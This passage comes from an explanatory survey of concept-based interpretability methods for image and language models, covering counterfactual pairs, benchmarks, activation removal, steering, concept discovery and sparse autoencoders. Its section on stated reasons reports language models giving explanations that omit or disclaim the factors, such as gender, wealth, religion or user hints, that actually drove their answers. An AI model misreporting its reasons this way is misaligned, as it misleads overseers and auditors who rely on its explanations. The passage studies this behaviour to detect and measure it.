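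Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a generative model that produces an image from a class label, a concept value and a random code. Changing the concept value while keeping the label and code the same gives a matched pair of images. They also tried working out the code for a real photograph and using it to generate a version with the concept changed.

They tested both methods on the pasted objects, where they knew the true effect. When the object appeared in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers, that effect was 0.69. Pairs the model generated from scratch gave an estimate of 0.65, but pairs based on real photographs gave only 0.35.

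A generative model can also learn the association that the analyst wants to remove. If bicycles usually appear with cars in its training data, it may add a car when asked for a bicycle. Erogullari and colleagues saw this kind of error when they added a "necktie" vector inside an image generator trained on celebrity photographs. The vector added moustaches and glasses as well as neckties. Comparing the images before and after this edit would measure the combined effect of all three, rather than the effect of the necktie alone. Their orthogonalised vector added the necktie and changed the rest of the face much less.

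Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The first treats the class itself as the concept, which should produce a large effect. On coloured digits the effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2. The second assigns a meaningless concept at random, which should produce almost no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. A generator that fails either check is probably giving wrong answers, but passing both does not prove that its pairs are good.

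### Benchmarks for text

For text, people can write the matched versions themselves. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what each one implied about the food, service, ambiance or noise. In a toy example, "excellent lobster" becomes "terrible lobster", while the decor and the rude waiter stay the same. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, each labelled by five people. In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

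The pairs show how a model's reactions differ from those of people. The table gives the average change in star rating when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for human raters and for a version of the language model BERT trained to predict the rating:

| Aspect | Human raters | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

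Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned. The effects rank in the same order, but the effect of service was about 45% larger for BERT than for the raters.

They then tested whether explanation methods, including TCAV, could predict the effect of each edit on the model without seeing the edited review. Most did worse than a simple baseline. To predict what would happen if the food in a review were bad, the baseline finds another real review with bad food and the same opinions on everything else, runs the model on both reviews, and takes the difference. The test put TCAV at a disadvantage, because it had no information about whether an edit made the food better, worse or unmentioned. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone using an inherited model, because the baseline needs only labelled texts and the ability to query the model.

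A person who edits a text can only guess what it would have said if the facts had been different. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guesswork by generating both the facts and the text. It defines rules under which, for example, a job applicant's gender affects their education and work experience. The rules produce a list of facts, which GPT-4o turns into a personal statement. To make a matched pair, the researchers change one fact, use the rules to update any facts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same template and background details. *LIBERTy* also includes a dataset of interviews with nurses about workplace violence and another of forum posts about symptoms.

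The table shows how well some of the methods predicted the effects on five models. Lower errors are better. The last column shows how often a method correctly predicted which of two changes had the larger effect on a class's probability. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Method | Error | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar real text, using a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 74% |
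| Find a real text with the same predicted concepts | 0.45 | 69% |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 49% |
| Remove the concept from the activations (symptom posts only) | 0.65 | 46% |

Finding similar real texts again worked best. A method that combined TCAV with Shapley values ranked concepts for whole datasets, but in the two published examples it identified only one of the three most important concepts.

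The poor result for rewriting is surprising because language-model rewrites had beaten matching in earlier work on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well there because they are good at imitating human edits, which were the standard of comparison. In *LIBERTy*, the rewriter would have to reproduce the effects of rules it has never seen.

The better standard depends on what the analyst wants to know. In *LIBERTy*, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education, so a model that does not use gender could still change its output. An employer who wants to know whether the model itself discriminates should change the gender and keep the education the same.

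Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which they used without further training, were less sensitive to demographic concepts, possibly because of safety training. The published figures mostly support this, but in the nurse interviews GPT-4o was more sensitive to race than the other four models.

### Testing a language model's stated reasons

Matched pairs can also show whether a language model's explanation of its own answer is true. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

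To measure this, Matton and colleagues use a second language model to list the concepts in each question and write versions with each concept changed or removed. For each concept, they calculate its causal effect, which is how far the change shifts the distribution of answers, and the share of explanations that cite it. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. A model scores well if its explanations often cite the concepts that affect its answers and rarely cite the others.

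One question described a rich man checking an oven temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

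Both models usually replied that the answer was undetermined, giving the ambiguity of the men's actions as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both often picked the man who was asking for help, even though his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think safety training made the models decline to choose when a question mentioned social status, and that the models' explanations did not reveal this.

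GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question and GPT-4o scored −0.34. A substantial effect of wealth remained hidden despite GPT-3.5's good score, so an analyst should look at the individual concepts as well as the score. Over 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely because there were so few questions.

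Newer models have the same problem. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) added a hint to factual questions, such as a remark that the user liked one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, Qwen3.5-9B credited the hint in 22.5% of its explanations and Gemma-4-12B in 12%, after a correction for answers that would have changed by chance. The faithfulness scores on such questions were 0.27 and 0.34, respectively.

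The proposed remedy is to ask the model for an answer and an explanation, delete from the question every concept that the explanation did not cite as an influence on the answer, and ask again in a new conversation. This works through an ordinary query interface, and it raised the scores to 0.87 and 0.92. On social-bias questions, where the models started between 0.62 and 0.78, the gains were smaller and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The procedure makes the second answer fit the explanation but does not explain the first answer, so it is more useful for making future decisions than for investigating past ones.

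*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more favourable view of self-explanations. It argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and that models' explanations do help. Luo and colleagues used a score based on this idea:

$$\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

where $a$ is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. An improvement from 60% to 70% scores 0.25. On the questions with hints, the scores were −0.08 for Qwen3.5-9B and −0.19 for Gemma-4-12B, so the explanations made the observer's predictions worse. On the social-bias questions, scores for three models ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. The hint questions were an especially hard case, because the researchers had selected those on which the hint changed the answer. An explanation may therefore be a fair guide on ordinary questions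 and still fail when something improper has influenced the answer, which is when an auditor needs it most.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary between identical prompts, so all these tests have to allow for chance. Matton and colleagues, for example, collected 50 responses to each version of a question.

### Searching for unstated influences

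An analyst can only edit concepts they have thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search and applied it to seven models from 2025 that decided on job interviews, loans and university admissions:

1. A language model reads 30 example applications and suggests concepts that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one that promotes the concept and one that diminishes it. A second model rejects concepts whose edits also change something else.
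3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. A statistical test compares how often the decision flips in each direction, with a correction for the number of concepts tested.
5. The procedure reports a concept if its effect is significant and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

If $D^+$ is the number of applications accepted only in the version that promotes the concept, and $D^-$ the number accepted only in the other version, then the effect among $N$ applications is $(D^+-D^-)/N$. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. Over 2,500 applications, that means about 90 more were accepted only in the minority-religion version than only in the other. Of the responses where the decision flipped, 12.4% cited religion.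 In one pair, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern for one version of the applicant and acceptable for the other.

Most unstated effects in hiring were between 3 and 5 points. Every unstated gender effect favoured women, and every unstated effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The search also found influences that earlier studies of the same hiring data had not tested, such as a preference for Spanish speakers in one model.

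The researchers checked the procedure by giving a model secret instructions to favour or penalise particular concepts. The procedure detected 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly left out all 40 biases that the model stated openly.

Arcuschin and colleagues regard their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests discard borderline results. That reasoning is doubtful, since effects overestimated by chance are also more likely to pass a strict test. For a third of the reported biases, the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

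A more serious gap is that the procedure counts a concept as stated even if the model's explanation mentions it only as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often produced such explanations, for example describing an applicant's background as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The procedure would therefore miss a case where gender affects the decision but the explanation calls it irrelevant, even though that is worse than not mentioning gender at all.

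The edits are another weak point. The second model rejected 42% of the suggested concepts, and some flawed edits probably remained. Analysts who use a language model to write matched pairs should read a sample of them before trusting the result.

### Removing a concept from the activations

An analyst with internal access can leave the input alone and remove the concept partway through a run. If $h$ is the activation and $v$ is a concept vector of length 1, then

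$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

removes the part of the activation that lies along $v$. This is called projection. The rest of the network then runs as usual on $h'$.

In the small network from the first section, one photograph had an activation of (2, 1), a zebra logit of 5 and a horse logit of 4. If the direction for stripes is (1, 0), projecting it out changes the activation to (0, 1). The zebra logit becomes 3 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 and the horse logit becomes 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, so the network now predicts "horse".

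This result may not prove that the network needed the stripes, because zero may be a value that no real photograph produces. Abraham and colleagues warn that interventions can easily put a network into implausible states. If the first activation value averages 1.8 in the audit set, setting it to that average gives (1.8, 1), with logits of 4.4 for zebra and 3.8 for horse, so the answer stays "zebra". Replacing a concept's activation with its average is usually a milder test than setting it to zero, and an analyst can run both.

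One projection may not remove all the information about a concept, because a new classifier might find it along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a classifier, projects out its direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats. A later method, LEACE, removes in one calculation everything that a linear classifier could use. Both methods can leave information that a nonlinear classifier could still use.

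Yanai Elazar and colleagues used INLP in 2021 for a test they called amnesic probing. They removed grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since any large deletion may harm the predictions. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

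*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared the internal concepts active when five language models wrote out step-by-step reasoning before answering with those active when they answered directly. The two sets overlapped substantially, but here too the overlap did not show whether the shared concepts drove the answers. Finding that out required testing whether the answers depended on them. Some of the concepts the answers depended on never appeared in the written reasoning.

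Subtracting a concept's vector can remove other information too if the vector is imprecise. Erogullari and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair, using photographs in which a timestamp appeared mostly on blond people, often with a white box. The classifier learned to rely on the timestamp. Subtracting an ordinary timestamp vector improved its accuracy slightly on photographs with added timestamps, but lowered it considerably on photographs without them, because the subtraction also removed something else the classifier needed. An analyst who saw only the drop in accuracy could have attributed it to the wrong concept. Subtracting an orthogonalised vector worked well on both sets.

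Removal had mixed results on the benchmarks. On the restaurant reviews, INLP tied for first at predicting the direction of an edit's effect. On the symptom posts in *LIBERTy*, LEACE did worse than every method that looks for similar real texts, but better than language-model rewrites, which had an error of 0.67. The two tests differ in the model, the text and how the researchers made the pairs, so they do not show which removal method is better.

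### Backup pathways

A removal that has no effect does not prove that the concept is irrelevant. Many networks have connections that skip layers, so the same information can reach the output by more than one route. Suppose a network measures stripes once in the layer under test and once on a route that bypasses it, and computes the zebra logit as the larger of the two:

$$\text{zebra logit}=\max(a,\,b)$$

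If a photograph gives $a=5$ and $b=5$, the logit is 5. Removing stripes from the layer sets $a$ to 0, but the logit stays at 5 because $b$ is still 5. Editing the stripes out of the photograph sets both to 0, and the logit falls to 0.

Editing the input is therefore a useful check when removing a concept from the activations does not change the output, because the edit changes the concept before the model processes it along separate routes. If the edit changes the output, the analyst should look for the concept in other layers or remove it from several layers at once.

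### Replacing one activation with another

Instead of deleting a concept, an analyst can copy its value from another input. Let $h_A$ be the activation for a striped zebra and $h_B$ the activation for the same photograph with the stripes edited out. The analyst runs the network on the first photograph and replaces $h_A$ with

$$h'=h_A+(v\cdot h_B-v\cdot h_A)\,v$$

This replaces the first photograph's value along the stripes vector with the second's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. With $h_A=(2,1)$, $h_B=(0.5,3)$ and $v=(1,0)$, the result is $(0.5,1)$, and the zebra logit falls from 5 to 0.5.

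Copying one direction, or one part of the layer, tests whether the difference in output comes from there. Copying the whole layer would be a mistake. If all the information passes through that layer, the network will give the second photograph's answer, here a zebra logit of 3 × 0.5 − 3 = −1.5, regardless of what it uses to recognise zebras.

Copying a value has an advantage over using zero because the network has produced the copied value before. But there may be no real photograph that produces the resulting mix of activation values from the two photographs, especially if they differ in more than the concept.

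### Adding a concept vector

The opposite of removal is to add a concept, which researchers call steering:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If adding the stripes vector makes the network answer "zebra" more often, that direction can influence the output. Tests of a single concept cannot show whether the direction influences only the intended concept.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested it on sentences with known labels for four concepts: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject. They studied two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and took their directions from sparse autoencoders, which produce candidate concepts without labels. For each concept, they chose the feature whose activity matched the labels best. They then set that feature to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the model's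 last layer to measure how much every concept had changed. Their selectivity score was

$$\frac{\text{change in the target concept}}{\text{sum of changes in the other concepts}}$$

ignoring the signs of the changes. Earlier measurements had suggested that the features were well separated, since most of them responded to only one concept. But average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the kind of autoencoder and how strongly the concepts were linked in its training data. At 0.25, the side effects added up to four times the intended effect, though each one was smaller on average because the sum covered several concepts. Some individual features did better, with selectivity as high as 1.29.

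The side effects arose because a single feature changed several concepts by itself, not because features interfered with each other. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the effects of steering each alone.

The study is a limited guide to real models. Its sentences came from a simple grammar and covered only four concepts, while real text contains many more and has no complete set of labels, so side effects would be harder to notice. The probe on the last layer also gives only an estimate of what the model would write.

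Even perfectly selective steering would not show that a model normally uses the direction. Suppose a network computes its zebra logit as

$$a_1+\max(0,\,a_2-10)$$

and that $a_2$ never exceeds 3 for a real photograph. The second term is then always zero, so $a_2$ has no effect on any ordinary prediction. Adding 12 to an $a_2$ of 2 raises the logit by 4, and an analyst might conclude that the network relies on it. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence of a similar split in language models, where the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output.

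The analyst can reduce this risk by recording the range of $v\cdot h$ over ordinary inputs and keeping the steered value inside it. In this example, the analyst could then raise $a_2$ to at most 3, which would not change the logit.

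## Finding concepts the analyst did not name

TCAV scores only the concepts an analyst thinks to test. An analyst can collect photographs of rulers to test whether a model uses them as a shortcut, but only after suspecting that it might. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which Kim co-wrote, describes this as a severe limit on concept testing, because the possible concepts are endless and people may pick the wrong ones.

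### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched. They called a model "spurious" if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if they switched less than 10% for every shortcut.

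When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes by name, TCAV showed that the model relied on them, but it often failed to detect reliance on the blur even when they tested for it by name. When they tested only other concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the spurious models' scores and the normal models' scores. The test may have been too weak to detect a difference, but an analyst would have seen nothing unusual. TCAV at least did not wrongly flag normal models, whereas saliency maps often highlighted the tag in models that did not use it.

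The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. The table gives the median rating for classifiers that did rely on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
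|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifiers. Explanations made unwarned participants a little more cautious, but they still gave a rating of 3, which would not stop anyone from deploying a model. On her website, Kim says of unknown shortcuts that "if you don't know what they are, you can't test them."

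Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations often contain the missing information in a form people can't see. For each planted signal, they used pictures of simple shapes to train 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to recognise which kind of model an explanation came from. It learned from explanations of 140 models and was tested on explanations of the other 60. With a stripe as the signal, the classifier was right 83% of the time from heat maps, 88% from influential training examples and 71% from a concept-extraction method, compared with 50% for guessing. On pictures without the stripe, accuracy with the concept-extraction method fell to about 60%.

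Someone with an inherited model does not have 140 similar models with known faults to learn from, so this result offers them little immediate help. Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity measures in the earlier study. In a simulation, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on a measure where perfect maps scored 1. That weakens the numerical comparisons between saliency maps, but not the study of 200 people.

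### Suspicions from experts

When Quanta Magazine asked Kim what to do if people don't know which concepts to test, she mentioned work on discovering concepts automatically, but said that keeping people involved was the crux of interpretability. In Google Brain's medical projects, experts usually had a list of concepts already and did not want a machine to supply one. The doctor who worked on the diabetic retinopathy model was excited about TCAV because it let her test her many hypotheses.

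A suspicion can also come from reading through a model's predictions. Kim imagines doctors who notice that a model often predicts cancer for images with a bluish artifact and then test "blue" as a concept. This works for faults that experts notice, but a radiologist who has spent years ignoring the tag in the corner of an X-ray may never think to test it.

### Automatic concept extraction

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), finds candidate concepts in the images themselves. For one class, it works as follows:

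1. Cut 50 photographs into patches of similar pixels, at three levels of detail. Each photograph gives 15 large patches, 50 medium ones and 80 small ones.
2. Resize each patch to fill the network's input, run it through the network, and record its activation at a late layer.
3. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Keep the 40 patches closest to each centre.
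4. Discard clusters that have few patches or come from few photographs.
5. Use each remaining cluster as a set of concept examples and compute its TCAV score.

The researchers applied ACE to 100 classes in Inception V3. For police vans, the tyres and police logo mattered, but the asphalt did not. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. They then looked at 50 training photographs of basketball and found jerseys in 48. A user without the training data could not count jerseys this way, but could test the model on photographs of a basketball with no players.

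Removing the five highest-scoring concepts made the network misclassify over 80% of the photographs it had got right. The researchers also scattered patches from a class's top four concepts across a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still gave the right label more than 80% of the time. For example, it could label an image "zebra" from scattered patches of zebra skin.

People could see that the patches in a cluster belonged together. Thirty participants picked the odd one out in 99% of questions about ACE's clusters, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on what to call a cluster, and on average only 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym of it.

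ACE finds only concepts that occupy a patch of the image, and it may split one concept into several. In one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similar scores. The fourth step is a bigger problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because if a hospital tag appeared in only 5 of the 50 photographs, ACE would probably discard it as too rare.

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, raise two further objections to ACE. It cuts up the image without regard to what the network has learned, and the network may react strangely to a small patch stretched to full size. Their method leaves the image whole and clusters the activations at each position in the network's feature maps. To check how much information the clusters keep, they let each position vote for the class of its nearest cluster. On bird photographs, this gave 75.2% accuracy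 with the last block of layers, against 79.1% for the original network. Using the last three blocks gave more detailed maps, but accuracy fell to 52.8%. The method learns its clusters from labelled training images, which the user would have to replace with an audit set.

### Matrix factorisation

A cluster is a poor description of a patch that shows both stripes and grass, because the patch can belong to only one cluster. Matrix factorisation instead describes each activation as a mixture. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, take random crops of images and put their activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop. They then look for two smaller matrices that solve

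$$\min_{U\ge0,\;W\ge0}\;\tfrac12\lVert A-UW^\top\rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a component that serves as a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each component a crop contains. The double bars mean that the method minimises the squared error over all entries.

Suppose a layer produces three values and the method finds two components, (2, 0, 1) for stripes and (0, 3, 1) for grass. A crop with activation (4, 3, 3) is then two parts stripes and one part grass:

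$$(4,3,3)=2\times(2,0,1)+1\times(0,3,1)$$

The amounts can't be negative, so components add up and never cancel each other out. The activations can't be negative either, which is true of any layer that sets negative results to zero. To explain a new photograph, the analyst keeps $W$ fixed and finds the amounts that best reproduce the photograph's activation.

More than one factorisation may fit the same activations exactly. Suppose two crops have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). The components (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce them exactly, with each crop a mixture of both. The components (2, 1) and (1, 2) also reproduce them exactly, but with each crop made of a single component. An analyst could therefore reach different conclusions about what the layer represents, depending on which factorisation was used.

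Fel and colleagues choose images by the model's predictions instead of the correct labels, so that the analysis includes the model's mistakes. For example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". A heat map showed which part of the picture mattered but not why. CRAFT traced the label mainly to two components that the researchers recognised as dirt and ski trousers, both common in photographs of people with shovels. This explanation is believable, and an analyst could test it by changing the ground or the astronaut's legs in the photograph.

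If a component mixes several concepts, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the concepts may separate. To rank components, it varies their amounts and measures how much each contributes to the variation in the output, including through interactions with other components. Fel and colleagues prefer this to TCAV's gradients, which they expect to be noisier in layers further from the output. In their tests, CRAFT's explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict a model's answers in two of three scenarios.

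### Names from language

With CRAFT and ACE, a person still has to look at the crops and decide what they show. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, choose the names first. For each class, a language model suggests 25 short descriptions, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP then scores how well each description matches each part of a photograph. To direct CLIP to one part, the method draws a small red circle there. The scores form a fixed matrix $S$, so only $W$ remains to be found:

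$$\min_{W\ge0}\;\tfrac12\lVert A-SW^\top\rVert_F^2$$

Here each row of $A$ is the activation at one position in one photograph.

The researchers compared this method, LAD, with CRAFT and two other factorisation methods, ICE and FACE. Their insertion and deletion tests add or remove concepts instead of parts of an image, and higher scores are better on both.

| Method | Insertion, everyday photographs | Deletion, everyday photographs | Deletion, retinal photographs |
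|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.954 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.850 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.455 |

When the researchers let the method learn $S$ instead of taking it from CLIP, the deletion score on everyday photographs fell from 0.902 to 0.507, so the descriptions affected which directions the method found. But a method can score highly without them. FACE, which uses no language and fits its components to the classifier's outputs as well as its activations, did better on that test.

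LAD is less suited to finding unexpected concepts. A language model given only the class name will suggest features people associate with that class, and is unlikely to suggest a hospital tag. If the tag isn't on the list, the fit can only attribute the tag's share of the activation to the listed descriptions or leave it as error. The analyst could then see a sensible description credited with activation that came partly from a shortcut.

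In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues make it easy to test a much longer list of concepts. They run the same images through the inherited model and through CLIP, then train one linear layer, $Mf(x)+b$, to convert the model's activation $f(x)$ into CLIP's activation for the same image. CLIP can turn a phrase such as "in a tree" into a vector $t$ in the same space, so the analyst can compare any image with any phrase. Because the conversion is linear, the dot product between the converted activation and $t$ rises fastest along $M^\top t$ in the inherited model's activation space. An analyst could use that direction as a CAV without collecting any examples of the concept.

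Moayeri and colleagues checked the conversion by using phrases to classify images. Vision models trained without labels sorted photographs into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. For 28 attributes of objects, the scores had an average AUROC of 0.8, meaning that a random image with the attribute would score higher than a random image without it about 80% of the time. They also compared two collections of images and found that "indoors" matched one much better, because its photographs came from people's homes. A hospital could use the same comparison to see how this month's scans differ from last year's.

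As with probes, these tests don't show that the model uses the information. CLIP's biases can also produce a wrong name. In the skin-lesion study described earlier, the label "tattoo" actually referred to surgical ink.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation $h$ into a long list of mostly zero features, $z$, and then reconstructs the activation from the list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

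ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a feature's direction in activation space, and the matching entry of $z$ is the feature's strength. A common training loss is

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features. Training changes only the autoencoder, so anyone who can record enough of the inherited model's activations can use the method.

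The features need not match human concepts. Suppose a layer represents red along (1, 0) and triangles along (0, 1), and a red triangle has activation (3, 3). With one feature for each concept, both have a strength of 3 and the penalty is 6λ. With a single "red triangle" feature along (0.71, 0.71), the strength is 4.24 and the penalty is 4.24λ. If red triangles are common, the penalty favours giving them their own feature, even if the model handles colour and shape separately. Madsen and colleagues point out that a feature can help to reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the model's computation.

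Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with probes trained on ordinary activations. They chose conditions where they expected the features to help, including scarce data and mislabelled examples. The feature-based probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. An ordinary probe is therefore the simpler choice for a concept the analyst can label. The comparison doesn't measure how useful the features are for finding a concept nobody has labelled, which an ordinary probe can't do.

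The list of features also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Two analysts studying the same model could therefore list quite different concepts. Training several autoencoders and looking for features that recur is a sensible precaution, but it multiplies the computation required.

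A more damaging result comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values:

| Test | Random baseline | Trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
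| Changing outputs by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On artificial data with known features, trained autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. Finding a readable feature may therefore tell an analyst little about how the model divides up its information. The feature can still suggest something to test, and comparison with a random baseline would show how much the training added.

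Autoencoder features can also reproduce activations poorly when the inputs are unfamiliar. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change in the inputs, such as a switch to another language, can rotate the main directions along which activations vary. Suppose the training activations all lay along (1, 0), so the autoencoder's features cover only that direction. If new inputs produce activations along (0.6, 0.8), the features can reproduce only the first value, so 64% of the squared length is lost.

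Their remedy estimates the new main directions from unlabelled activations, rotates the features to match, and refits them. In their tests on language models, this matched or beat retraining the autoencoder on the new data. Each feature still responds to the same inputs with the same strength, but its direction has changed, so its effect on the output may have too. Lim and colleagues warn that a feature's old meaning may not carry over.

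### Explainers that produce images or sentences

Some methods train or adapt a generative model to describe the inherited one. Because a generative model already encodes much information about the world, its output can look right even if it reflects the generator's own training rather than the inherited model.

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, produce example images for a classifier without using any real photographs. They first apply a rotation $U$ to the classifier's last set of feature channels, to make each channel respond to one visual feature. They then adjust the prompts of a fixed image generator so that its pictures activate one rotated channel and as few others as possible. The measure is purity, taken at the position where the channel responds most strongly:

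$$\mathrm{purity}=\frac{Z_c}{\lVert Z\rVert}$$

$Z_c$ is the chosen channel's value at a given position, and $Z$ lists all the channels' values there. The third channel's purity is 2/3 if $Z$ is (1, 2, 2) and 1 if $Z$ is (0, 0, 2).

The purity score is calculated from the classifier's activations, which ties the pictures to the classifier. But the prompts start from the names of the classifier's classes, and a penalty keeps them close to that starting point. A picture of a tortoise may activate a channel because of the shell, while the legs and the sand are there only because the generator usually draws them. Covering parts of the picture and measuring the channel again would show which parts activate it. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may fail on concepts outside its training, and recommend a specialised generator for specialised fields.

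They also stress that the rotation leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged. This is guaranteed because the final layer undoes the rotation, so it is not evidence that the pictures are faithful. In a user study, people chose the explanation that belonged to an ImageNet photograph 73% of the time, compared with 57% and 59% for two methods that use real images. Each participant saw only three ImageNet examples.

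Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, produce sentences instead. Their method explains classifiers that combine text and images, such as one that detects hateful memes. It feeds the classifier's internal activation to GPT-2, a small language model, and trains it with four terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_\phi+\mathcal L_{TS}+\mathcal L_{IIT}+\mathcal R_{\mathrm{match}}$$

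- $\mathcal L_\phi$ teaches GPT-2 to imitate explanations written by people.
- $\mathcal L_{TS}$ trains a second classifier to recover the original prediction from GPT-2's output.
- $\mathcal L_{IIT}$ copies activation values from one input's run into another's, in both classifiers, and penalises differences between the resulting predictions.
- $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{match}}$ keeps the second classifier's weights close to the original's.

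The first term creates the risk. People wrote those explanations to justify a label, without knowing how this classifier works, so GPT-2 learns to write what a reasonable person would say. The other three terms are meant to tie the explanations to the classifier, but the connection is loose because the second classifier takes GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, added up over the whole sentence, instead of the finished sentence. Small differences in those scores could carry the information it needs while the sentence gives a different reason. A stricter check would change the feature that the sentence mentions and see whether the original classifier's prediction changes.

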